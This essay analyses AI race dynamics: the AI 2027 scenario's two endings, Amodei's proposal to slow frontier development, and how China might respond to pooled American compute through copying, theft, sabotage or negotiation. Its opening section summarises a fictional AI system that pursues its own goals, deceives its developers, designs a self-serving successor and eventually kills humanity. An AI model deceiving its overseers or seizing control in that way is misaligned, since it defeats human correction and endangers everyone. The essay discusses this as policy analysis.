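*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, has two endings that start from the same lead. In late 2027, the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, finds signs that its newest AI system has its own goals and is deceiving its developers. OpenBrain depends on this system for most of its research, and a Chinese competitor is only a few months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to continue.

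In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using the system and relies on quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. The system designs a successor that serves its own goals, and both countries give their AI systems more and more control over their economies and armed forces. In 2030 the AI systems kill humanity.

In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain restricts the system, brings in outside safety researchers and confirms that the system has been lying. It shuts the system down and returns to older, weaker models. From these it develops new ones whose reasoning people can read and check. To keep OpenBrain in the lead during this work, the president uses the Defense Production Act to give it most of the other leading American companies' compute, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. That increase equals about eight months of growth, calculated on the assumption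 that compute quadruples every year. The developers make a safe AI, and the United States reaches a settlement with China.

The slowdown ending is the clearest example of pooled compute making caution possible. It also shows the danger that Hadshar and Davidson describe, because the few people on the committee end up controlling the most powerful technology in the world. Both endings are fiction, so they are not evidence of how likely either decision is. But OpenBrain has the same lead over China in both when the committee meets, so the lead allows a slowdown but does not guarantee one.

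### Amodei's case for slowing down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI's improvement of its own successors "is starting to happen across the industry", and he wants developers to move slowly enough for safety work to keep up. According to the Indian news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate the speed of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

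Trump rejected slowing down because of competition with China. "Whoever wins AI wins", he said, according to CoinGape. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued in November that American laboratories need to stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

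The objection is correct that slowing down uses up a lead, but how fast depends on the plan. Suppose American models are seven months ahead. If American laboratories stopped completely and China continued at its present pace, China would catch up in seven months. If the American laboratories worked at half speed, it would take 14 months (calculations).

China might need longer than that. Its developers learn partly from American models and papers, so they would have less to copy if American progress slowed. The laboratories could also keep installing chips during a pause, which would preserve their lead in compute and let them speed up again afterwards, even if they lost some of their lead in models. They would lose much more of that lead, though, if AI research had begun to accelerate by itself.

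The closest American competitors are a bigger problem for any company that slows down alone. OpenAI's and DeepMind's compute differ by less than a month's growth, so neither could work at half speed for long without falling behind the other. This makes coordination between companies, Amodei's second step, the most important part of his proposal and one of the hardest. In the race model, a binding agreement between close rivals would have much the same effect as a merger, but it would leave power in several companies' hands. The White House accord includes regular meetings on industry standards, but its signatories made no commitment on how fast to develop AI.

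### How China might respond to a visible pool

China would probably notice an American national project quickly, because the project would involve well-known companies, thousands of employees and very large data centres. China's most direct response would be to pool its own chips. That would give it a much larger project than any of its companies has now, though it could not close the gap in compute. Chinese leaders might accept the harm to those companies if they believed that the American project could win the race outright. Since China doesn't seem to have pooled its compute yet, an American merger could prompt it to start the national effort that the merger's supporters want to beat.

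Theft would help China more than copying would, though China would still have fewer chips. A merger of the American laboratories would leave thieves fewer targets, but each would be more valuable. The Justice Department set up a task force in November 2026 to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). So the government has begun to treat AI theft as a national problem before any merger.

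If China could neither match the American project nor steal from it, sabotage would become more attractive. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a country that fears a rival's dominance in AI would try to disable the rival's project, starting with cyberattacks and possibly escalating to strikes on data centres. They think this threat could deter countries from trying to dominate, much as nuclear weapons deter attacks, and they oppose a Manhattan Project for AI partly because it would provoke sabotage. Putting most of a project's chips on one campus would make sabotage easier. A blockade of Taiwan would work more slowly, since the project would keep the chips it already had.

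It is very uncertain how soon China would take such risks. An attack on an American data centre could start a war, and China has less reason to risk that if it expects to remain only months behind. The danger would be greater if the American project seemed close to gaining a lead that China could never overcome. A very large lead might therefore make the leader more cautious, as in the race model, but the follower more desperate. The model leaves out the follower's desperation because its teams can only build AI faster or slower and cannot attack each other.

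Negotiation is the remaining option, and the two governments have already begun to talk. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They also agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the presidents' next meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new limits because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

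In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to Bessent. He told reporters that competition would not affect this agreement. That is plausible, because the agreement limits how the two countries use AI, not how fast they develop it. The presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

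None of these agreements limits how much compute either country can give to one project. Such a limit would be difficult to negotiate while the United States is far ahead, because the United States would give up much more than China. Compliance would also be difficult to check. Satellites can find large data centres, but they cannot show whose model the chips inside are training, and a project can spread its experiments over many sites. Inspectors would need access to the companies' records or the chips themselves, which neither government has offered the other.
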